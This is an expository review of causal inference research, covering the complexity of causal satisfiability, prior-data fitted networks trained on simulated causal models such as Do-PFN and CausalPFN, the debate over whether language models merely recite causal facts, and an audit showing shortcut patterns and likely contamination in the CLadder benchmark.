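*Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) proves that supplying a causal diagram never makes the search for a model easier in the worst case, and can make it harder. A diagram with every possible arrow rules out nothing beyond the causal order, so the problem with a diagram includes the problem without one. For statements with addition and Σ, supplying a diagram raises the interventional problem from PSPACE to NEXP. This is probably because missing arrows let the diagram specify exactly which variables a function may depend on. Without a diagram, Dörfler and colleagues needed counterfactual statements to specify this in their own hardness proof.

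Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, found the first provably manageable cases. They consider statements without multiplication or Σ. At the observational level, the time grows only polynomially with the length of the list if each variable has few values and the graph linking variables that occur in the same probability has low treewidth. For counterfactual statements, the total number of variables must also be small.

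Ganian and colleagues' method for counterfactuals extends the idea of the four kinds of patient. A single background variable selects a response function for every variable at once, and the method uses linear programming to find suitable probabilities for the selections. With yes-or-no variables in a fixed causal order, there are 128 possible selections for three variables, 32,768 for four and more than 2 billion for five. Ganian and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, their approach cannot extend to statements with multiplication. The method is therefore most useful for long lists of statements about very few variables.

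### The cost of training

Training starts with one model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to fit the data better, rather than examining every possible model. Each adjustment can take little computation. In Darwiche's circuits, working out how to change all the parameters for one record takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. It is harder to predict how many adjustments training will need and whether it will end at the best model. Darwiche says that how well such methods work on limited data still needs investigation when there are hidden variables.

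Rare evidence can also cause trouble when a neural causal model has to estimate each record's probability from random draws during training. If a record contains many values that depend on shared hidden causes, only a few draws may make it at all likely, and the estimate will be poor without a very large number of draws.

This matters for the identifiability test that trains two copies of a model, since the copies may give the same answer only because training failed to find a model that gives a different one.

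Researchers can also do most of the computation in advance by training a network on many simulated models, so that it can answer questions about a new dataset in a single forward pass.

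## Can a network trained on simulated worlds answer causal questions about new data?

Researchers can intervene in a simulated world as often as they like and record what happens. They can use these records to train a network that takes a table of observational data and predicts the effect of an intervention. The accuracy of its answers about a real dataset depends on how well the simulations match the process that produced the data.

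*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes several such systems. All are prior-data fitted networks, which train on many simulated datasets and can then make Bayesian predictions from a new dataset without further training. The "prior" is how likely the simulator is to produce each causal model.

### Training on simulated interventions

One of the first was Do-PFN, which Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained by repeating these steps for millions of simulated models:

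1. Draw a random structural causal model with up to ten variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, passed through one of three simple functions, plus noise.
2. Run the model to generate a table of observational records, with between 10 and 2,200 rows.
3. Simulate some new cases. For each one, record its traits before treatment, set the treatment to 0 or 1 from outside, and compute the outcome.
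4. Give the network the whole table, along with a new case's traits and treatment. The network outputs a probability distribution for the outcome.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to raise the probability it gave to the outcome that actually occurred in the simulation.

The network, a transformer with 7.3 million parameters, never receives the diagram or the functions. Training took 48 hours on one graphics card. The parameters stay fixed after training, and a user can enter a real table and get an answer in a single pass.

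Stith and colleagues explain that real data cannot replace the simulations because training needs the correct result of an intervention for any combination of traits and treatment, and real datasets do not contain this at sufficient scale.

In step 5, the best possible prediction is the distribution of outcomes among all the simulated cases that come with the same table, traits and treatment. Leaving out the traits, it is

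P(y | do(x), data) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | data)

where m runs over the simulator's models. The weight P(m | data) is proportional to how often the simulator draws model m, multiplied by the probability that m would generate the data.

### Why the answer is 0.65

Suppose a simulator produces only models A and B from earlier, each half the time. They generate the same data but give 0.8 and 0.5 for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The network's best answer is therefore the average, 0.65, however many rows the table has.

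The network's answer depends on how often the simulator draws each model. If the simulator drew model A three times out of four, the network would output 0.725, and if it drew only model A, the network would output 0.8. Each network would make the best possible predictions for its own simulator, so their training errors would not show which one to use for a real table.

Networks trained on simulated worlds do not refute the hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observational data can determine without further assumptions. The simulator supplies such assumptions by setting which causal models are possible and how likely each one is. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training method gives the best approximation for the simulated models, but they point out that this doesn't mean the network can estimate every causal effect.

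Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, observed the same averaging in a trained network. They generated data in which a treatment affected an outcome through a linear relationship with Gaussian noise, so the data could not show which variable was the cause. A network trained on all kinds of causal diagrams gave an equal mixture of the predictions for the two directions. When the researchers told a network the correct direction, its predictions matched the true effect.

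With a continuous outcome, such a mixture may be visible as a wide or two-peaked distribution. With a yes-or-no outcome it is invisible, because the network outputs 0.65 whether it is certain of that rate or gives equal probability to rates of 0.8 and 0.5. A network that predicted the rate instead of the outcome could distinguish these cases. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticises existing networks for giving only a single estimate, with no warning when an effect is unidentifiable. The single-estimate criticism does not apply to Do-PFN, which outputs a distribution, but a user still cannot always tell what its uncertainty comes from.

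### Do the simulated worlds contain hidden confounders?

Do-PFN's simulator covers a broad range of causal models, including some with hidden confounders, so many of the effects it produces are not identifiable. The simulator for another network, CausalPFN, lets the treatment depend only on recorded traits and chance, which rules out hidden confounders. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, which has separate networks for back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables, so users choose their assumptions by choosing a network.

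CausalPFN predicts average outcomes rather than single ones, so its output could in principle show two possible rates. But its simulator contains nothing like model B, so an ideally trained network of this kind would output 0.8 with high confidence when given a large table from either model.

Stith and colleagues report a theorem that CausalPFN's estimate converges to the true value as the number of records grows if and only if that value is identifiable among the simulator's models. They also report a proof by CausalFM's developers that a network cannot recover the true effect if its simulator leaves the effect unidentifiable, and they consider this a strong argument for restricting the simulator. However, the restriction guarantees a correct answer only if the real world also satisfies it. Removing model B from the simulator makes the network more confident, but it doesn't make model B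 any less likely to be true.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares CausalPFN, whose training simulator assumes that back-door adjustment is valid, with Do-PFN, whose simulator is broader. When back-door adjustment was valid, CausalPFN's error was 0.21 and Do-PFN's was 0.36. In a front-door setting, CausalPFN's error rose to 0.49, while Do-PFN's was almost unchanged at 0.37. Ordinary neural networks combined with the front-door formula did better than both in that setting, with an error of 0.23.

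### How accurate is Do-PFN?

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions more accurately than standard prediction methods, including a network trained on the same simulator to predict observational outcomes, so training on simulated interventions had improved its accuracy. Do-PFN was also about as accurate as software that had been given the correct causal diagram. On 500 further datasets with four to ten variables, it did as well on complicated diagrams as on simple ones. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, even without hidden confounders.

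In one of the six structures, a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN still had a lower error than the methods it was compared with. Its predicted distributions were wide, and its prediction intervals contained about the intended share of outcomes. For identifiable effects, the intervals were slightly too wide.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN uses subtle traces that the causal process leaves in the data. This is possible because the simulator uses only a few kinds of function, and that restriction can rule out some rival models. But a network can also score well by averaging the rival models' answers. For models A and B, always answering 0.65 gives a squared error of 0.0225. Always answering 0.8 gives 0 for one model and 0.09 for the other, or 0.045 on average. Averaging therefore halves the error without helping to identify the true model.

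A network can similarly be well calibrated across many datasets but wrong about each one. If half the datasets come from each model, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 65 per cent of cases overall. A network that always predicts 65 per cent is then perfectly calibrated, even though the correct probability for each dataset is either higher or lower.

The tests also favoured Do-PFN, because the six structures used the same three functions as its training simulator. Two more tests used real data on smartphone sales and law students' grades. Nobody had carried out the interventions, so the "correct" answers came from software that had fitted a widely accepted causal diagram to each dataset.

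*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. On five datasets that combine traits from real studies with simulated outcomes, Do-PFN's typical error for the average effect was 89 per cent of the effect's true size. Answering that the treatment had no effect would have given an error of 100 per cent.

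Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, cite evidence that such networks can do poorly on real medical data that differs from their simulations. They also object that users cannot see which assumptions the networks rely on for a particular dataset. They instead choose among several estimators by checking whether people whom an estimator represents as similar also have similar outcomes. This check can reveal that an estimator suits the data badly, but it could not distinguish models A and B.

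### Does more data remove the simulator's influence?

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) trained a network that processes every column of a table at once. For each column, it estimates how the outcome would change if someone raised that variable from one standard deviation below its average to one above. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the ideal estimate converges to the true effect if all the simulator's models that fit the data imply the same effect. Otherwise, it converges to the average of the effects those models imply, weighted by the simulator's probabilities, as in the 0.65 example.

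The theory also explains how a network can work out causal directions without a diagram. If it trains mostly on linear models with non-Gaussian noise and no hidden confounders, it can learn to infer the directions from the shape of the noise.

Flaxman and colleagues tested their network on 200 new models from each of eleven families. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.95 for linear models and 0.74 for linear models with hidden confounders. For variables that had no effect on the outcome, the average error rose from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome. A simple estimate based on each variable's correlation with the outcome did worse, at 0.62 and 0.60.

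The simulator can bias the answer even when the table records every confounder. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh et al., 2026) shows that existing networks can implicitly assume there is little confounding. For example, if the sickest patients tend to get a drug, the network's estimate of the drug's effect may include some of the effect of their sickness. This bias can persist as the dataset grows. CausalPFN's convergence theorem is limited reassurance, because it covers only the simulator's own models and does not specify how many records are enough.

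Their remedy adapts a standard statistical correction. It adds the average of the following quantity over all the records to the estimated effect:

(X − e) / (e(1 − e)) × (Y − Ŷ)

Here X is the treatment, e is the estimated probability that this person would get it, Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the predicted outcome. For a treated person, the expression is the prediction error divided by e. If only one in ten people with certain traits gets the treatment, each treated person's error is multiplied by ten, because that person also represents nine who weren't treated. With enough records, the corrected estimate and its uncertainty match those of a standard statistical method. The correction assumes there are no hidden confounders.

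In *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) build corrections into the training instead. One version changes the answers the network learns to predict, and another changes the mix of simulated models. They also prove that, without a correction, even an ideal network can approach the true answer slowly, and that a more varied simulator can make it slower. Developers who widen the simulator to cover more possible worlds may therefore need more data for each answer.

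### Adding a partial diagram

Reuter and colleagues let the user supply causal knowledge along with the data. For each ordered pair of variables, the user enters 1 if the first causes the second, directly or indirectly, −1 if it does not, and 0 if this is unknown. The user can often fill in some entries from the order of events, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. The researchers varied how many entries were known during training, so the same network can be used when all, some or none of them are known.

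They tested this on four of the partly real datasets by specifying that there was no hidden confounding. On three of them, the error in the estimated average effect fell from 67 to 49 per cent of the true effect, from 46 to 17 per cent, and from 99 to 70 per cent. On the fourth, where the numbers of treated and untreated people were very unequal, the error rose from 98 to 109 per cent. CausalPFN did best overall on these datasets, all of which satisfy its assumption.

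Wrong entries quickly made the predictions worse, while replacing correct entries with "unknown" did much less damage. A user who is unsure about a relationship is therefore better off marking it "unknown". But the method assumes there are no hidden variables, so a user who suspects one has no way to enter it.

### Predicting bounds instead

Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network for cases where there may be a hidden confounder. The user enters the data and a limit on the confounder's strength, and the network predicts the lowest and highest possible answers. Training is harder than for Do-PFN because a simulated model has only one true effect, so the researchers had to find the bounds by searching for other models that would produce the same data within the limit. Once trained, the network can quickly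 compute how the bounds change as the limit is relaxed.

For the table of models A and B, suppose confounding can shift the unseen rate of Y = 1 by at most 20 percentage points from the observed 80 per cent. The unseen rate applies to only half the cases, so the answer for do(X = 1) is between 0.7 and 0.9. These bounds do not depend on how often the simulator produces each model, but a trained network can only approximate them.

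*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a network that outputs a probability distribution over the possible answers to a counterfactual question. Javurek and colleagues argue against this output when an effect is not identifiable, because the prior alone determines the distribution within the bounds on the effect. A decision-maker who trusts the simulator may still want the probabilities, but one who doesn't should use only the bounds.

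### Adding other experiments

A network can also take as input the results of experiments on variables other than the treatment of interest. Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) describe three possibilities in *CIDER-FM*: the treatment's effect may already be identifiable from observational data, it may become identifiable once the experimental data are added, or it may remain unidentifiable, though perhaps with narrower bounds.

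As an example of the second case, suppose investigators want to know how cholesterol affects heart disease. They can assign diets but not cholesterol levels, and they assume that diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol. One hidden trait affects both diet and cholesterol, and another affects both diet and heart disease. Adjusting for diet does not work, because the two traits become related among people with the same diet. If the investigators assign diets at random, neither trait affects diet, so people on the same diet with different cholesterol levels can be compared fairly.

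Gao and colleagues prove that adding data from an experiment on another variable cannot increase the average squared error of the ideal prediction. The error falls by the average squared change that the new data make to the prediction, which cannot be negative. In one test, they gave the network 256 observational records, then added either 64 more or 64 records from such an experiment. Its predictions were sharper with the experimental records. The proof concerns an average over the simulator's models, so an experiment could still make the answer worse for a particular dataset.

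### Learning both outcomes together

Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn to predict one outcome at a time. Danisman and colleagues train the network to predict a pair of outcomes for each case, which no real dataset contains. They generate the pairs by simulating each case twice with the same background variables, once with the treatment and once without it.

This can improve estimates of average effects, because noise that affects both outcomes cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Retraining Do-PFN this way reduced its typical error on the five partly real datasets from 89 to 31 per cent of the true effect. The two outcomes were generated independently in these datasets, so the improvement did not require the simulator to model their relationship correctly. The change made no significant difference on average for CausalPFN. In theory, the advantage disappears with unlimited training.

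Joint training also lets the network predict how much the effect varies between individuals. Among people with the same recorded traits, the variance of the effect is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes with and without treatment, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If both standard deviations are 10 points of blood pressure, the effect has a standard deviation of about 14 points when ρ is 0, 10 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1. A trial can measure σ₁ and σ₀, but it can only put bounds on ρ.

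The earlier networks treat the two outcomes as independent, whereas a jointly trained network learns their correlation, ρ, from the simulator. On Do-PFN's six structures, joint training improved a combined measure of width and accuracy for the predicted ranges of individual effects by 55 to 77 per cent, both for Reuter and colleagues' network and for Do-PFN. But ρ was close to 1 in these tests wherever the researchers could calculate it, as one would expect from a simulator that adds the same noise to the outcome whether or not someone is treated.

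Data can change the network's estimate of ρ by ruling out some of the simulated models. The relative weights of models that fit the data equally well depend only on the prior, which is how often the simulator produces each one. If it produced the two worlds behind the half-and-half trial equally often, the network would put the probability that a treated patient who recovered had needed the drug at 50 per cent, which is wrong in both worlds.

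Danisman and colleagues also used real data on twins, treating one twin's outcome as what would have happened to the other at a different birth weight. Joint training reduced the squared error of the predictions by 22 to 48 per cent compared with older networks that used a random value of ρ from the range the data allowed. The older networks did equally well mainly when ρ was about 0.5 to 0.7, the range that other researchers have reported for twins. The simulator therefore provided a useful guess about how similar twins' outcomes are, but twins are different people, and the data do not show both outcomes for either of them.

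## Is a language model limited to observational data?

Engineers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next word of text that people wrote. The model does not act on anything during this training, but some of the writers had run experiments, and others were explaining what causes what. The hierarchy theorem, which limits what can be learned from observational data, therefore may not rule out reliable answers about interventions. Researchers disagree about whether a model can do more with such text than repeat it.

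Strictly speaking, the text is a set of observations of people writing. The theorem therefore implies that text alone does not in general determine what people would write if someone intervened, such as by paying them to praise a drug. But the theorem does not similarly limit what a reader can learn about the drug from their writing. For example, a reader could use a trustworthy report of an experiment on X to work out whether model A or model B is correct.

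### The causal parrots argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept that text contains causal information but argue that language models merely recite it. In one of their examples, a scientist could use measurements from many towns and mountain ranges, given some assumptions, to infer that temperature falls with altitude. Someone who had only read this on Wikipedia could give the same answer, but would have no answer for two variables that nobody had written about.

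They call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem because the data themselves contain causal assumptions. To make this precise, they define a meta causal model, a structural causal model whose variables can be facts about another causal model. One model is meta with respect to a second if one can answer interventional questions about the second from the observational probabilities of the first.

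Their example starts from the finding that countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth raises both. In a simplified version, three fair coins represent a country's wealth and two other influences. Chocolate consumption is high if the wealth coin and the second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the wealth coin and the third coin do. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share with many laureates at a quarter, but no one could work this out from records of chocolate and laureates alone.

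We can now add a meta model with a single variable, W, whose value is the causal diagram of the first model. The interventional question about countries then becomes an observational question about W, because anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates and conclude that the answer is a quarter.

In a language model's training data, sentences take the place of W. The sentence "altitude affects temperature" tends to occur in the same body of text as the question "does altitude affect temperature?" followed by "yes", because the same physical fact led people to write both. A model can learn this correlation between words without learning anything from measurements. If the writers had been wrong, the same training would have taught it the wrong answer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact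 was in its training data and giving that answer minimised its training error. They conclude that we cannot expect it to generalise.

Pearl told Mackenzie that text had changed his view of the hierarchy, but he had a similar reservation. He thought ChatGPT had no causal model in which to store new knowledge. He said that someone who had guided it through the firing-squad puzzle would have to start again with a problem about inoculations that had the same causal structure.

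### The tests of 2023

Proving the conjecture would require finding the meta model behind the training text, showing that causal facts are the answers that minimise training error, and showing that language models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues considered the first two infeasible or extremely difficult and tested only the third.

Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and its successor GPT-4 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45 per cent right, and GPT-4 got all of them right. On 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what can be inferred about a table if a ball rolls off it, GPT-3 got 61 per cent right and GPT-4 got 92 per cent. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on an earlier version of their paper, but could not check.

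Their results on invented words are harder to explain as recitation. Six questions were about causal chains of made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six. The training text may well have contained the rule that causes form chains, but it is unlikely to have contained facts about Quabs. If applying a known rule to new names counts as recitation, the conjecture becomes much weaker. Six questions are very few, but GPT-4's improvement shows that GPT-3's failure was not due to a limit on what can be learned from text.

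Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested recitation more directly by using two small models whose training text is public. One collection of this text contains the phrase "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. The models were generally more accurate on relations that the text mentioned more often. Feng and colleagues also made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words, inserted them into documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained one of the models further on those documents. Accuracy rose with the number of mentions (correlation of 0.97 across the four levels).

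A model that remembers frequent facts best may still be able to reason with them. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues described a situation before asking about a causal relation. For instance, rain causes flooding in a city with poor drains during a monsoon, but light rain in a well-drained city does not. On one set of relations, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "yes" 69 per cent of the time without a description, 92 per cent when the description supported the relation and 27 per cent when it counted against it. A model that only repeated the most common statement would not change its answer in this way. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions itself, but human annotators largely agreed with it about their effect.

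### Reported experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reply to the parrots argument by separating how a learner gets data from what the data describe. A learner is passive if it cannot influence what happens, whereas data are observational if nobody intervened. Experimental results are still interventional data when someone only reads about them, and Lampinen and colleagues argue that the same holds when a language model trains on them. Such results appear in scientific articles and in programmers' accounts of fixing faults, which may list each change, its result and the reason for it. They also showed that agents trained only on records of others' experiments could then experiment successfully themselves. They think people's explanations may supply the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl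 said was missing in 2018.

Text also records ordinary decisions. In *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that a model can pick up causal reasoning by imitating accounts of what someone knew, what they did and what happened. What the person knew is important because it may include the confounder. If the notes in the hospital example recorded hypertension as the reason for a prescription, a reader could adjust for it. Notes that listed only prescriptions and deaths would be as misleading as the hospital's table.

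Learning from reports works only if they are mostly true. Feng and colleagues found that exact statements of correct causal relations were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones in the two collections they searched, but the relations were largely common sense. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that confounding is still a challenge and note that medical researchers continue to argue about it. A model trained on those researchers' articles will also learn the mistakes in them.

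### How to tell recitation from application

A correct answer shows that a model is applying causal knowledge only if its training text did not contain that answer. Well-known causal problems are therefore unsuitable tests. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) reports that language models could reconstruct missing parts of widely used test diagrams, which suggests they had memorised them. By contrast, *DMCD* (2026) found no sign that its language model was recalling the published diagram of a chemical plant. The model seemed to work out the causes from descriptions of the variables.

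A new experiment is a better test. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* used 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants, which had measured 469 effects, such as how far a message changed people's opinions. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers asked GPT-4 how people with various backgrounds would respond under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as its predicted effect. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

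A model would find it hard to achieve this correlation by reciting results, since many had not been published. But the correlation would be the same if every predicted effect were twice the true size. People have also written a great deal about how Americans respond to messages. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, cautions that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding their behaviour. The study is good evidence that a model can extend what it learned from text to new interventions of a familiar kind.

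Feng and colleagues' method of planting relations would allow a stricter test, because the experimenter would know exactly what the documents left out. One could insert the statements that A causes B and that B causes C into separate documents, using nonsense words in place of the letters, and never mention A and C together. A model that only repeated what it had read could not work out that changing A will affect C, or that holding B fixed will prevent this if A affects C only through B.

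### Does a model know how common things are?

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* that answering an interventional question usually requires combining causal assumptions with the observational distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. A model with the wrong distribution may therefore answer interventional and counterfactual questions wrongly, even if its causal diagram is right.

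In the hospital example, an error in one proportion could lead a model to recommend a harmful drug. Suppose the model has the right diagram and the right survival rates for patients with and without hypertension, but assumes that 60 per cent of patients have hypertension instead of 23.75 per cent. The adjustment formula then gives 61 per cent survival if everyone takes the drug and 54 per cent if nobody does. The true figures are 25 and 40 per cent.

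Plečko and colleagues tested models against ten sources of American data on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. They set 75 tasks involving one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age, and 94 involving two to five. They questioned the models in two ways. In the first, they asked, for example, whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and treated the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its estimate for the population. In the second, they asked for the probability directly, in bands of five percentage points. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than a crude guess, such as equal probability for every answer, and 100 meant its figures were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones.

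| Method of questioning | Best average score, one characteristic | Best average score, two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about a person | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

These models all had publicly available parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on a selection of 63 of the harder tasks, but still not well. Answering with the overall average for every group would have scored 46 there. If a score of 46 had been the zero point, every model would have scored close to zero.

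Plečko and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. Training two small models on 2,500 short biographies that matched the survey data did not help consistently either. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The large difference between the two methods of questioning suggests that some of the error came from how the researchers extracted the estimates. A model may give "no" a high probability because "no" is the best single answer about a 16-year-old, even if it would give a different number when asked for the share of 16-year-olds for whom the answer is "no".

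The theoretical point does not depend on the scores, but it applies only to answers that must be calculated from an observational distribution. If an article reports a trial of the drug, a model can apply the results to similar patients without knowing how common hypertension is. The firing-squad puzzle requires no probabilities.

Plečko and colleagues also question methods that use language models to improve causal estimates. In a randomised trial, however, poor predictions need not bias the result. An analyst can have a model predict each participant's outcome from traits recorded before treatment, then subtract the prediction from the actual outcome. Because treatment is assigned at random, the errors are the same on average in both groups and cancel in the comparison. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a method of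 this kind. The predictions must be independent of who was treated, and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) warns that they might not be if the model's training data included the trial's outcomes.

### Systems that no text describes

Suppose a factory gives a language model a log of two readings from a new kind of machine. If the log calls them "pressure" and "temperature", the model can draw on what people have written about other machines. If it calls them X and Y, and the readings match the table for models A and B, the answer for do(X = 1) could again be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Text about other systems can narrow this range only if it gives some reason to think that they resemble this one.

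Someone would then have to experiment on the machine, and the model would have to use the results correctly. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) found that small models can fail at this. Xun trained them on simulated worlds and tested them on 50 worlds in which X raised Y but a hidden confounder made the two negatively correlated. Each model received four records from a world and had to predict the effect of setting X. A model that received only records of interventions on X got the direction right in 41 worlds. One that received two such records and two observational ones got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19.

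Given only observational records, the model got the direction right in 7 worlds, even though all its training predictions were about interventions. This was expected, because Xun had chosen worlds where the correlation was misleading. The mixed case is more worrying, because the model had relevant evidence and often contradicted it. Giving it four intervention records alongside the observational ones did not solve the problem, but removing the observational records did, without retraining. These networks had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. The problem persisted in a version with almost a billion parameters, but the experiment does not show whether models trained on ordinary text share it.

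Even a perfect collection of reports cannot settle counterfactuals about a particular case unless it also justifies further assumptions, because nobody has seen both outcomes. Text sometimes supplies what is needed. The firing-squad puzzle states all the rules, so the answer can be deduced. A pharmacologist might explain why a certain drug cannot harm anyone, which would justify assuming monotonicity. Without such an explanation, neither a model trained on every report of the half-and-half trial nor the doctors who ran it could work out whether a patient who recovered had needed the drug.

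## Do language models reason causally on benchmarks, or match patterns?

A test can separate causal reasoning from causal knowledge by putting everything needed for the answer into the question. The best-known example is CLadder, a program that generates such questions, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023. It picks a causal diagram, some probabilities and one of ten kinds of question, turns them into a short text, and computes the correct yes-or-no answer from the underlying causal model.

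The hospital example could become an item in this style. The text would specify that hypertension affects both the prescription of a drug and survival, and that the drug affects survival. It would also give the figures: 23.75 per cent of patients have hypertension, and 100 per cent of these survive with the drug and 70 per cent without it, compared with 1.6 and 30.7 per cent of other patients. The question would be whether the drug raises the chance of survival. Adjusting for hypertension, as before, gives 25 per cent with the drug and 40 per cent without it, so the answer is no.

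Other items use fixed rules instead of probabilities. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reprints one in which a room goes dark if a candle has wax and someone blows it out. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if nobody had blown it out. The answer is again no.

Early language models did little better than chance on CLadder. Chang and Geng's *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a GPT-4 score of 64 per cent from the original 2023 tests. For an audit, Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the program that produced CLadder (*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 71 per cent of these correctly. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, answered 81.4 per cent correctly without reasoning first and 94.7 per cent when it reasoned first.

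### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues found that someone who knows how CLadder's questions are usually written can often answer them without causal reasoning. Many questions about a treatment's average effect begin by giving the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it. Comparing these two numbers almost always gives the right answer, even when the text contains five other numbers. The comparison would fail for the hospital, where treated patients survived more often even though the drug lowers survival.

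Another shortcut works on questions about collider bias. Talent and good looks may be negatively correlated among famous actors even though neither affects the other, because an actor who lacks one needed the other to become famous. In CLadder, the answer is always no if the question is whether such a correlation means that one cause affects the other, and always yes if the question is whether it means there is no effect.

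To see how far shortcuts could go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether certain words occurred. It got 87 per cent of the questions right. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of two language models. (There were only 74 questions on what to adjust for.)

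| Question | Random forest | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an outcome | 93.8 | 62.9 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 63.2 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| How learning of one cause changes the probability of another | 92.2 | 72.8 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 62.5 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Average effect | 96.8 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
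| What to adjust for | 62.2 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Indirect effect | 81.5 | 63.9 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Counterfactual under fixed rules | 48.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| All questions | 86.8 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

The auditors also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background statement, the causal diagram or both lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities left too little information to calculate an answer. Scores then fell further, but they were still 11 to 21 points above chance.

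Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models were most likely trained on CLadder's questions and learned its patterns. The questions have been public since 2023 and many copies exist. Other researchers noticed OpenAI's o4-mini producing CLadder-style text unprompted.

### Do the models use the shortcuts?

The audit shows that a high score on CLadder is poor evidence of causal reasoning, since a classifier that cannot reason also gets one. But the scores by question type suggest that the language models often succeed in a different way from the classifier. GPT-5.5 got 94 per cent of the counterfactuals under fixed rules right, though the forest's shortcuts didn't help on those questions.

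The models also do worst where shortcuts work best. A simple pattern answers every collider bias question correctly, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 59 per cent right and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 70 per cent. On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, where comparing two numbers is nearly always enough, no language model in the audit matched the forest's 99 per cent. This suggests that the models had not learned the most obvious patterns, though they may have learned subtler ones.

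The deletion results have other possible explanations. If a question gives survival rates by drug and hypertension, along with the share of patients who have hypertension, a competent reader can guess the diagram. Some questions can also be answered without the numbers. If two variables in a diagram both affect a third and have no other connection, neither affects the other, whatever the probabilities. Clarke and colleagues count this as a pattern that gives the answer away, but reading it off the diagram is ordinary causal reasoning. A model that must answer yes or no without the numbers can also guess from background knowledge of the story's subject.

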